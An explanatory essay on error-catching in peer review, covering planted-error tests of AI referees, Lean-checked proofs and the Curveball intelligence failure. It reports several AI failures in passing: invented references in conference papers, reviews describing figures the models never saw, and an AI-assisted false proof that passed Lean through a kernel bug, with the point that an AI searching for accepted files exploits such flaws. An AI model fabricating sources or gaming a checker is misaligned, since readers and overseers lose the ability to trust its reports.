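Besides finding errors, referees ask authors to describe their methods more fully or tone down their conclusions, and a count of planted errors doesn't measure this work. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* describes a randomised trial in which giving some manuscripts an additional review by a statistician improved their reporting. Fuller reporting may help a later reader notice a mistaken analysis, but it doesn't correct the mistake.

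Editors filter out some papers themselves. The journal in the statistical trial received 327 manuscripts, and its editors rejected 196 without consulting a referee. They rejected another 16 after reading the referees' reports. Those 16 had clearly lower initial quality scores than the papers the editors accepted.

An editor also has more than one report to work from. If each referee finds 29% of the major errors, as on the first *BMJ* paper, and each misses errors independently of the others, two referees would together find 49% and three would find 64%. The gain is probably smaller, because referees tend to notice the same things. Suppose that 60% of referees would spot each of three obvious errors among the nine, but only 13% would spot each of the other six. The average referee would still find 29%, but three together would find only 54%, because the second and third reports would mostly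 repeat the obvious errors. A statistician's report may add more than a second report from a specialist in the paper's subject, who is likely to miss the same things as the first specialist.

### More papers, invented references and less useful polish

AI has made papers much quicker to write, and referees' time has not grown to match. arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month from October 1, 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), it called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit doesn't restrict how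 many people submit. The totals don't show how many of the papers AI wrote, or how many are bad.

Many of these papers go on to journals and conferences, where people have to review them. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, notes that one machine-learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), received 19,814 submissions for 2026 and needed about 80,000 reviews. To get that many, organisers must recruit less experienced reviewers or ask existing ones to do more, and neither is likely to raise the share of errors that reviewers catch.

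AI has also brought a new type of error into accepted papers, because language models sometimes invent references with plausible authors and titles. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported in January 2026 that about 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, contained around 100 such references. Those papers were only about 1% of the total accepted. An invented reference proves that the authors never read the work they cited and suggests that no referee tried to look it up, though the paper's results may still be correct.

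Invented references are among the easier fluent errors to catch, since software can search for every title in a reference list. (Courts face the same problem with invented case citations.) A reference to a real paper that does not support the claim is harder to catch, because somebody has to read the paper.

An editor who must reject more than half of all manuscripts without outside advice may reasonably take clumsy prose or inconsistent notation as a sign of careless research. AI can now tidy up both, which makes it harder for editors to decide where to look.

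### A planted-error test of AI referees

AI could also do some of the reviewing. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested twelve AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all of which appeared after the models' training data ended. Each reviewer received one clean copy of every paper and three altered copies. Each altered copy contained four planted errors, one of each of four types, and each type appeared at a different level of severity in each copy. One paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so there were 357 planted errors rather than 360.

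| Type of error | Subtle example | Blatant example |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Quoting a cited result as 16.5% instead of 14.3% | Calling an upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays a lower limit |
| Numbers | Giving a constant as 370 in one place and 360 elsewhere | Giving 140 galaxies in the abstract and 14 in the text |
| Mathematics | Reversing the sign of a minor term | Adding a mass to quantities that have no units |
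| General issues | Writing "affect" for "effect" | Contradicting the paper's findings in its abstract |

Six of the twelve reviewers were single language models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each counted as two reviewers, one given a one-sentence request for a referee report and the other given 978 lines of detailed instructions. Two more were Claude Code, an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.7 and can write programs and fetch papers, again with a short and a long prompt. Three were existing AI reviewers that anyone can use. The last was Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves. It combines models from three companies with compulsory checks.

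The table gives the results for nine of them. The last two columns show what share of each system's complaints about clean copies were false alarms. This differs from the share of sound papers a system would wrongly criticise, because a review contains several complaints and the clean copies also had real faults.

| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False complaints, astrophysics | False complaints, machine learning |
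|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 28.8% | 34.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
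| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro, though an editor would have had no obvious way to tell this from a report by either model. Of the three public reviewers, one from Stanford found 40.7% of the astrophysics errors, and the other two found less than 3% in either field. One of these two was OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, and that training evidently did not teach it to find errors.

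Longer instructions helped most where the model had done badly without them. Much of the improvement came from naming the kinds of error to look for. GPT-5.5 with a 471-word prompt that did little more than list these kinds found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors, about as many as Skepthical. But 17.1% of its complaints about clean copies were false, compared with 2.8% of Skepthical's. An editor or author has to investigate every complaint, so this difference matters even though the detection rates are similar. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable: across the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues.

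Blatant errors were usually easier to find than subtle ones, but not always. In the machine-learning papers, reviewers found 71% of the subtle general errors but only 45% of those in the middle category. The subtle errors were typos and similar slips, while the middle category included methods that did not match the results and references to evidence missing from the paper. AI-written manuscripts probably contain fewer typos, leaving reviewers with the errors that are harder to notice.

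AI models also marked the reports. A panel of three decided whether each report had identified a planted error. One of the researchers independently re-marked the reports on one paper and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the detection rates may be slightly too high. Nobody checked the false-alarm figures in this way, and the AI judges agreed with one another much less on those.

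These rates are not comparable with the 30% in the *BMJ* trial. The *BMJ* planted errors of method, such as biased randomisation, and finding them requires judgement about how a trial should be run. Zubeldia and colleagues planted small errors that a reader can locate and prove, and deliberately excluded flaws such as missing controls and inadequate experiments. They also didn't give the papers to human referees, so their test cannot show whether AI reviewers are better or worse than people.

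### Why running code helps with numbers

One of the astrophysics papers described a method about 200 times faster than the standard one, which cut a calculation from 13 hours to 4 minutes. The planted error changed 4 minutes to 6. Both versions read equally well, so a reviewer has to divide 13 hours by 200, which gives 3.9 minutes, to catch the error. A language model that only reads the text may do the division correctly, get it wrong or never attempt it. A program always gets it right, provided that the model copies the numbers correctly and sets up the right calculation.

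With the long prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 detected 79.1% of numerical errors in astrophysics without tools and 91.1% with the tools in Claude Code, where it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts. Its detection of mathematical errors rose from 55.0% to 71.4%. With the short prompt, it had the same tools but wrote no scripts, and it found fewer errors than it did without tools. The tools made no significant difference on the machine-learning papers, which had fewer equations and figures to check.

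Skepthical requires the calculation. Two models from different companies separately list numbers in the paper that should agree, quoting the passage where each appears, and the system keeps only the entries that both listed. A third model then reads each quoted passage without seeing the number the others recorded, and reports the number it finds. If all three match, a fixed program does the arithmetic. Blinding the third model in this way catches cases where a model has misread or made up a number.

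The weak point is the earlier step, when the models choose which statements to check. The numerical errors that this part of Skepthical missed were in statements the models had not chosen. The computer-algebra audit, which checks mathematics, contributed even less. It found only seven of the 31 mathematical errors that Skepthical's reviews identified, and models that read the whole paper found most of the rest.

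Calculation also cannot show that a paper started from the right formula. In the black plastics paper, a script would have caught the multiplication error if a model had used one to check it, but probably not the misinterpreted formula, because arithmetic based on the wrong formula can still be correct.

### Why reading the cited papers helped in only one field

Citation errors were the hardest type for most systems. All the planted ones misdescribed real papers; the test included no invented references. A model that works only from the manuscript has to rely on what it learned about the cited work in training. Skepthical downloads the cited papers for up to 13 of the most important or most suspicious claims and has a model check each claim against only the attached paper. The table compares its detection of citation errors with that of the systems that used the long prompt.

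| Reviewer | Citation errors found, astrophysics | Citation errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 57.8% |
| Claude Code | 26.7% | 60.0% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 53.3% |

Reading the sources gave Skepthical a clear lead in astrophysics but none in machine learning, where the other systems had caught up. This is partly because the planted errors differed. In machine learning, somebody familiar with the field could reject 14 of the 45 citation errors without opening the source, for example when a famous method was credited to the wrong paper. In astrophysics, only 4 of the 45 were like this.

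Zubeldia and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about a quarter of the three single models' improvement. The models also found more of the errors that seemed to require the source, so they can probably recall more of the machine-learning literature. The estimate depends on how one AI model sorted the errors in a single pass, but both explanations suggest that looking up a source helps most when the reviewer does not already know what it contains. It therefore helps editors most in small or obscure fields, where human referees who know the literature are also harder to find.

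Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers, but its records show it never did, much like a human referee who could look up a reference but doesn't. Skepthical still missed about half of the citation errors, most often because it hadn't selected the misleading claim to check.

The best systems also missed different errors. Skepthical missed 20% of the numerical errors in astrophysics and Claude Code with the long prompt missed 9%, and the correlation between their results was about 0.04. At that correlation, both would miss about 2% of the errors. The correlation was equally low for citations, but each system missed so many that both would still miss about 40%. These estimates rest on only 45 errors of each type, but they suggest that an editor would gain more by adding a different AI system as a second referee than by running the first one twice.

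### Two open models that found far fewer errors

Alharbi obtained much worse results from two models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. He planted 145 errors in 55 ICLR submissions and left contradictory evidence in place elsewhere in each paper, so that a careful reader could find them. The models detected 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. When also told to cross-check the paper's claims, they detected 22.2%.

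Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the models. Pixtral-Large dates from November 2024, well before the leading models in Zubeldia and colleagues' test. But a newer model doesn't always find more errors, since Gemini 3.1 Pro also found only about 12% of them in that test with the short prompt. Prompts had a large effect in both studies. An instruction to verify nearly doubled detection for the open models, and the long prompt more than doubled it for Claude Code.

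The errors differed too. Alharbi had removed the reference lists to hide who wrote the papers, so he did not test citation errors, which most systems in the other study found hardest. That should have helped his models. But he planted no typos, and some of his errors contradicted a figure, which neither model could reliably check. Pixtral-Large, reading the text alone, noticed 67% of invalid statistical claims, such as a result described as significant with a p-value of 0.08, and 36% of numbers that contradicted the results. Qwen noticed 28% and 1%. Neither noticed any case in which the text reversed the direction of a trend. Nobody has run both sets of models on the same errors with the same prompts, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

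The open models were less likely to find errors and gave higher scores when they were given the figures. When they were given only the text, half of their reviews described figures that the models had not received. Such a review contains fluent errors of its own, and an editor who trusted it would be worse off than with no review.

The models' scores were of little use for choosing papers. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 out of 10 to the papers they clearly rejected and 6.8 to those they clearly accepted. The two models, reading text alone, gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. Alharbi also had Qwen act as editor, with the full manuscript and both models' reviews. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6.

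The models did not share human reviewers' tendency to favour authors from prestigious institutions. Qwen's average score was 7.43 when the authors were hidden, 7.44 when they appeared to come from highly ranked universities and 7.38 when they appeared to come from obscure ones. Pixtral-Large's scores were similarly unaffected, and changing the affiliation did not significantly affect how many errors either model found.

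## Mathematical proofs checked by referees and by computers

A mathematical proof contains all the evidence for its theorem, so a mathematics referee, unlike a medical one, can in principle check everything. In practice, few referees read every line. A long proof can run to hundreds of pages, skip steps that its authors consider routine, and depend on earlier papers that the referee has never checked. Referees usually begin with the strategy, ask how it gets around the obstacle that stopped earlier attempts, and test the main claims on simple cases. They then read the new or suspicious steps closely and take much of the rest on trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result.

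A referee can easily miss a wrong sign in a step they skim. The expression x² − 2x + 1 equals (x − 1)², so it is never negative. If the last plus becomes a minus, the expression equals −2 when x is 1. A proof that needs the expression never to be negative then fails, though the sentences around it read just as well as before. The multiplication error in the black plastics paper changed an estimate but not the finding that the chemicals were present. In a proof, however, every later step that uses the wrong one loses its support, so the theorem may still be true but remains unproved.

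### The referees of the Kepler proof

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. The American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. Its argument, about 250 pages long, reduced the problem to thousands of cases, and ruling them out took three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

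The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. In 2003, after years of work, the panel's head, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that they never would, because they had run out of energy. The journal published the argument in 2005 anyway. The panel was candid about its doubt, but its 99% figure is hard to interpret because there was no series of similar verdicts to check its calibration against.

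Hales then led a project to rewrite the whole proof in a form that a computer could check. He and his collaborators finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines of code (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Mathematicians have since accepted the Kepler conjecture as a theorem without reservations.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can verify every step. Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular among mathematicians. The user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean's formal language. Lean then turns the proof into a form that a comparatively small program, the kernel, checks against fixed rules of logic. Users can also cite anything in Mathlib, a shared library that now holds nearly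 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, as Hales notes.

The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* uses a tiny theorem about the word "and" as an example. One way to write it is:

```
theorem swap_sides (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and states that, for any propositions *A* and *B*, if "*A* and *B*" holds, then "*B* and *A*" holds. The letter *h* stands for a proof of "*A* and *B*", which is a proof of *A* paired with a proof of *B*. The second line proves the theorem by swapping the two halves of *h*. The kernel works out what each half proves and accepts the new pair because its first half proves *B* and its second proves *A*, as the statement requires. If the author had forgotten to swap the halves, a mistake that a tired reader could miss on page 200 of a manuscript, the kernel would have found a proof of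 *A* where it needed a proof of *B* and rejected the file.

The kernel checks only the file, so it treats a proof the same way whether a famous professor, a student or an AI model wrote it. A rejection is less informative than an acceptance, because the kernel may reject a sound argument for a true theorem when the author has left out a step that any specialist could fill in. People used to supply all these steps by hand, which is largely why the Kepler project took so long.

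AI systems now do most of this work. Hales reports that Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Individual mathematicians can translate the proofs in their own papers into Lean with a subscription to a leading AI model, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how.

### How far to trust the checker

The kernel is a program and can contain bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, which exposed a missing check in the kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The developers posted a fix an hour after his report. Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug, because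 an earlier stage of the software catches the faulty input. The false proof bypassed that stage by sending its definitions directly to the kernel.

One precaution is to run a proof through a second kernel written by somebody else. But Kumar's file had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, which had an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its developer had carried over that part of the design. Its errors were correlated with the official kernel's, much as two radiologists with the same training may miss the same tumour.

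The nanoda case is more troubling. Two separate bugs should rarely let the same bad proof through by chance, but an AI model that searches for any file the checkers will accept is not choosing at random, whereas Knight and Leveson's test cases were random. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. De Moura concludes that a second kernel is still worthwhile if users keep both up to date. Once developers have fixed a bug, anyone can recheck old proofs with the new version, whereas a journal cannot send thousands of old papers back to better referees.

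In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself. He has a point, since few readers could audit Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proofs. But readers can rerun the kernel's check, and they cannot rerun a referee's private judgment. Checking the largest proofs takes unusual hardware. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof on his own machine. He declined to vouch for it until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

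### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The proofs in the manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 arrived faster than anyone could referee them. Twelve referees had spent years on the Kepler proof alone. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and reported full or partial solutions to 372 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

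OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Only one contained the sign error, which invalidated an argument, but Retraction Watch reports that the other two relied on a construction that failed with that argument. By October 10 another 14 papers had needed repairs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes this as normal for research at this level.

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code and that the three withdrawn ones did not. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). A reader who could not follow the mathematics could therefore still tell which papers had a machine-checked proof. Whether a paper has such a proof is much better evidence of its correctness than the prose, which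 gave no hint of the sign error.

But of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, while the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always stated the main theorem. It had posted code to go with each paper, and the Xena Project suspects that some of it was unfinished. If the code does state the main theorem and the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is proved, and a referee's opinion can add little.

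OpenAI's six papers of December 2026 address the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns spaces that resemble a four-dimensional sphere. Lean accepted a proof that one such space is a counterexample, so the conjecture is false. The papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but Lean did not check that claim, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

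### Errors in the enormous theorem

Computers can also check proofs that people accepted long ago, and so show what referees missed. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished checking the classification of finite simple groups, often called "the enormous theorem". A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification sorts them into several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

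Most of the mistakes they exposed were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables, and conditions an author forgot to state. But in 34 places, or about once every 440 pages, Axiom had to depart from the published argument in a way it considered noteworthy. Specialists may already have known about some of these. They certainly knew about one large gap. Mathematicians announced the classification as complete in 1983 but filled that gap only in 2004, in a paper of 1,221 pages, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

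The most serious of the 34 concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. Huxiu reports that a key claim in John Walter's 1986 proof was false, with the group PSL₂(49) as a counterexample. Human readers had not caught the error in 40 years. It stopped the translation because a false claim has no valid proof for the kernel to accept. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on a repair, which rests on a new theorem and on Solomon's work from 1976.

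Cook (2026) stresses in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem itself is true. The classification is true as well. The specialists were right to believe these results but mistakenly thought they had proved them. This is encouraging evidence of their judgment, but anyone who reused Walter's false claim in another proof would have had no warning that it was false.

### What the checker leaves to people

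A kernel verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement. Somebody must still decide whether the formal statement says what its readers think it says. The Xena Project gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In words, if *n* is at least 3, then no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover the mistake, because no proof exists. A mistake that makes a statement weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the statement can still be proved, and the proof establishes less than people believe.

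People also make such mistakes when they describe formal proofs. *The Footprint Moved*, published on the website Artificial Wasteland, describes an audit of the site's 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. Most visitors would read those statements rather than the proofs.

Definitions can be harder to check than statements. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand what Axiom proved about simple groups, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which are not yet in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that they are right. If the code described one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and therefore unprovable.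 This reasoning does not rule out a definition that is too broad, because a list that includes too much is easier to prove complete.

A correct formal proof also does not guarantee that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. An AI system asked to translate a proof into Lean may prove the same theorem in a different way. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The Lean proof does not match the written one. It still establishes the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's method has to check the paper.

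A proof checker's kernel cannot detect missing credit, since leaving out a citation breaks no logical step, or tell whether a paper meets the profession's other norms. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), the mathematician Fournier-Facio argues that OpenAI now participates fully in high-level research and should therefore meet the same academic standards as everyone else. A spokesperson replied that the company took responsibility for the correctness of its results and met the standards expected of human mathematicians. Only people who know the field can judge whether the company met those standards, though a kernel can help to settle whether its results are correct.

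People also have to decide which results deserve attention. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) defend a view they first published with Alan Perlis in 1979, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising, generalising and using it. They call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" because it uses up the limited attention this process depends on. Walter's proof weakens their view as an account of correctness, because a false claim remained in the proof through four decades of this process. Their argument about attention is stronger, because a kernel can confirm hundreds of theorems without explaining why any of them is true or giving anyone a reason to study one rather than another.

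Mathematicians who favour formal proof share some of this concern. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is optimistic about AI's role but warns that rushing to put all of mathematics into Lean would be more likely to do lasting damage than good.

### Claims that a machine can check

Other professions can use this kind of check only for claims they can express in a formal language, with agreed rules for what follows from what. The reference dose in the black plastics paper meets this condition, because it is calculated as 60 × 7,000. The amount of flame retardant in a spatula does not, because it is a measurement, and a computer can verify only what someone calculates from it. A radiologist's all-clear is even further from meeting it, because no set of definitions and rules leads from the pixels of a mammogram to the conclusion that a woman has no cancer.

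Engineers can only partly verify a computer program by proof. They can prove that it meets a formal specification, but people have to write the specification and may leave out something that users need, just as the mistaken version of Fermat's theorem left out the condition that the numbers be positive. Much expert work also mixes calculation with observation and judgment. Someone who commissions such work from an AI system can ask for the formal part separately, with a proof or a program that anyone can run, and have people check the premises.

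## Intelligence analysis, from source checks to scored forecasts

Intelligence analysts tell governments what other countries and armed groups are doing or are likely to do next. They can seldom observe events themselves, and some of their evidence comes from people who may be lying. Collectors recruit and question human sources, or gather satellite images and intercepted messages. Analysts turn the results into written judgments. In the United States, the most authoritative judgments appear in a National Intelligence Estimate, which the intelligence agencies agree on. Years may pass before anyone learns whether a judgment was right.

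### Curveball

In an October 2002 estimate, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They relied mostly on one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who said that Iraq was producing germ agents in mobile laboratories. Four months later Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, showed illustrations of the laboratories to the United Nations and described an accident in one that had killed 12 Iraqis. Curveball was the main source for both, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators found no evidence that the laboratories had existed. Curveball had made them up, and the CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

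The wording of US assessments had become more certain while the main source stayed the same. In December 2000 analysts wrote that a single source "suggests" that Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 they judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. A year later the estimate stated flatly that Iraq "has" biological weapons.

A presidential commission investigated how this happened and found that US officers had not been able to question Curveball before the war. A foreign intelligence service interviewed him and passed on the results, but refused direct access, saying that he would not speak to Americans. The Pentagon's Defense HUMINT Service, which handled human sources, distributed almost 100 reports from him without trying to verify who he was or what he could have seen. Its officials thought their job was only to pass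 on the reports, and that analysts would validate him. But analysts could judge only whether his story was plausible and consistent, not whether he had been where he said he was. Travel records later showed that he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident.

Analysts could check Curveball's account against satellite images without interviewing him. Images of one site showed a wall across the path that he said the trailers used, and two foreign services had pointed this out by 2001. The analysts set the problem aside, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. When CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the discrepancy.

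The CIA neglected an even easier check on another part of the case against Iraq. From October 2002 it had access to documents about a supposed purchase of uranium from Niger. It knew some officials doubted they were genuine, but it did not examine them for months. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the forgeries as soon as it reviewed the papers.

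Curveball's story also had much less independent corroboration than it seemed to. The estimate attributed the mobile laboratories to multiple sources, but the three others had supplied only one report each. The Defense HUMINT Service had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Some of what analysts counted as corroboration would have been true even if Curveball was lying. Some buildings stood where he said they did, and US contractors confirmed that his laboratory design would work. A CIA officer who distrusted him objected that knowing where the buildings were showed only that he had been there.

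Others shared that officer's doubts, but the doubts carried less weight as they moved up the CIA. In autumn 2002 a representative of the foreign service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator, and warned that the service would deny this publicly. The division chief passed the comment on but considered it "no big deal", because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence. At a meeting that December, the doubting officer argued with a weapons analyst who defended Curveball. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the master of the case, and wrote in his summary that the intelligence community had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review". He had relied on the analyst's command of the subject, although the dispute was about whether anyone had tested the source.

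Participants give conflicting accounts of how much the CIA's two most senior officials then heard. The commission found no evidence that anyone told Powell.

### What Directive 203 requires

Congress ordered reforms in 2004. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence agencies, then wrote Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of rules for written analysis. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), includes nine "tradecraft standards", several of which address faults in the 2002 estimate.

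Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including each source's access to information and possible motives. They must separate evidence from assumptions and from their own judgments, and explain what would follow if an important assumption proved wrong. They must assess plausible alternatives and say how a judgment differs from earlier ones. They must explain how uncertain they are, using fixed terms for probability. The other standards concern relevance, clear argument, accuracy and the use of graphics. Under the accuracy standard, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

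| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgment is, whereas likelihood describes how probable the event is. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can have high confidence that heads has an even chance. An analyst might call a coup likely after hearing one rumour of it, but have low confidence in that judgment. Because readers easily confuse the two, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

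The 2002 estimate judged that Iraq "has transportable facilities for producing bacterial and toxin BW agents", where BW stands for biological warfare. Using only what some US officials knew at the time, an analyst following the directive might have written:

> Iraq is likely to have mobile facilities for producing biological agents. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests almost entirely on one defector whom US officers have not been allowed to question. A foreign service that also receives his reports doubts that he is fully reliable, and satellite images contradict his description of one site. We assume that he saw the work he describes. If he did not, we have little evidence that the facilities exist. He may have invented or exaggerated his account to gain asylum. In December 2000 we could not confirm that Iraq had produced such agents, and our main source has not changed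 since then.

This version is less persuasive than the original, as it should be. The division chief who assumed there was other evidence would have learned that there was hardly any. The judgment would still have been wrong, because the rules govern how analysts present a conclusion and cannot supply the missing interview. Even when good analysts use "likely" correctly, 20–45% of the judgments they describe that way should turn out to be false.

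The directive also requires agencies to grade their reports against the standards, and graders often disagree. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using eight of the nine standards. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything below 0.4 counts as poor. A single trained grader's scores had a reliability of 0.37. Averaging three graders' scores raised this to 0.61, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90. The graders were current or former humanities research students, so experienced reviewers might agree more often, though real reports are harder to assess. The experiment did not test whether high-scoring reports are more accurate, and agreement among graders would not show that they are.

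### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

US agencies also teach structured techniques for reaching a judgment. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised. An analyst lists hypotheses across the top of a table and evidence down the side, then rates each item against each hypothesis from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). A small matrix for Curveball, with illustrative ratings, might look like this.

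| Evidence | He worked on real mobile laboratories | He invented them |
|---|---|---|
| His account is technically detailed | +2 | 0 |
| Buildings stand where he said | +1 | +1 |
| Another source reports mobile production | +1 | −1 |
| Images show a wall across the trailers' path | −2 | +1 |
| Years of searching have found no laboratory | −1 | +2 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−3** | **−1** |

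The analyst removes evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, such as the location of the buildings, then adds up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. In this example, it is that Curveball invented the laboratories. A full analysis would include other hypotheses, for example that the laboratories existed but he had only heard about them.

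ACH does not count the positive ratings because supporting evidence can be misleading. People readily find facts that fit the explanation they already favour, a tendency known as confirmation bias, and many of those facts would fit a rival explanation too. Looking for evidence against each hypothesis is meant to counteract this bias.

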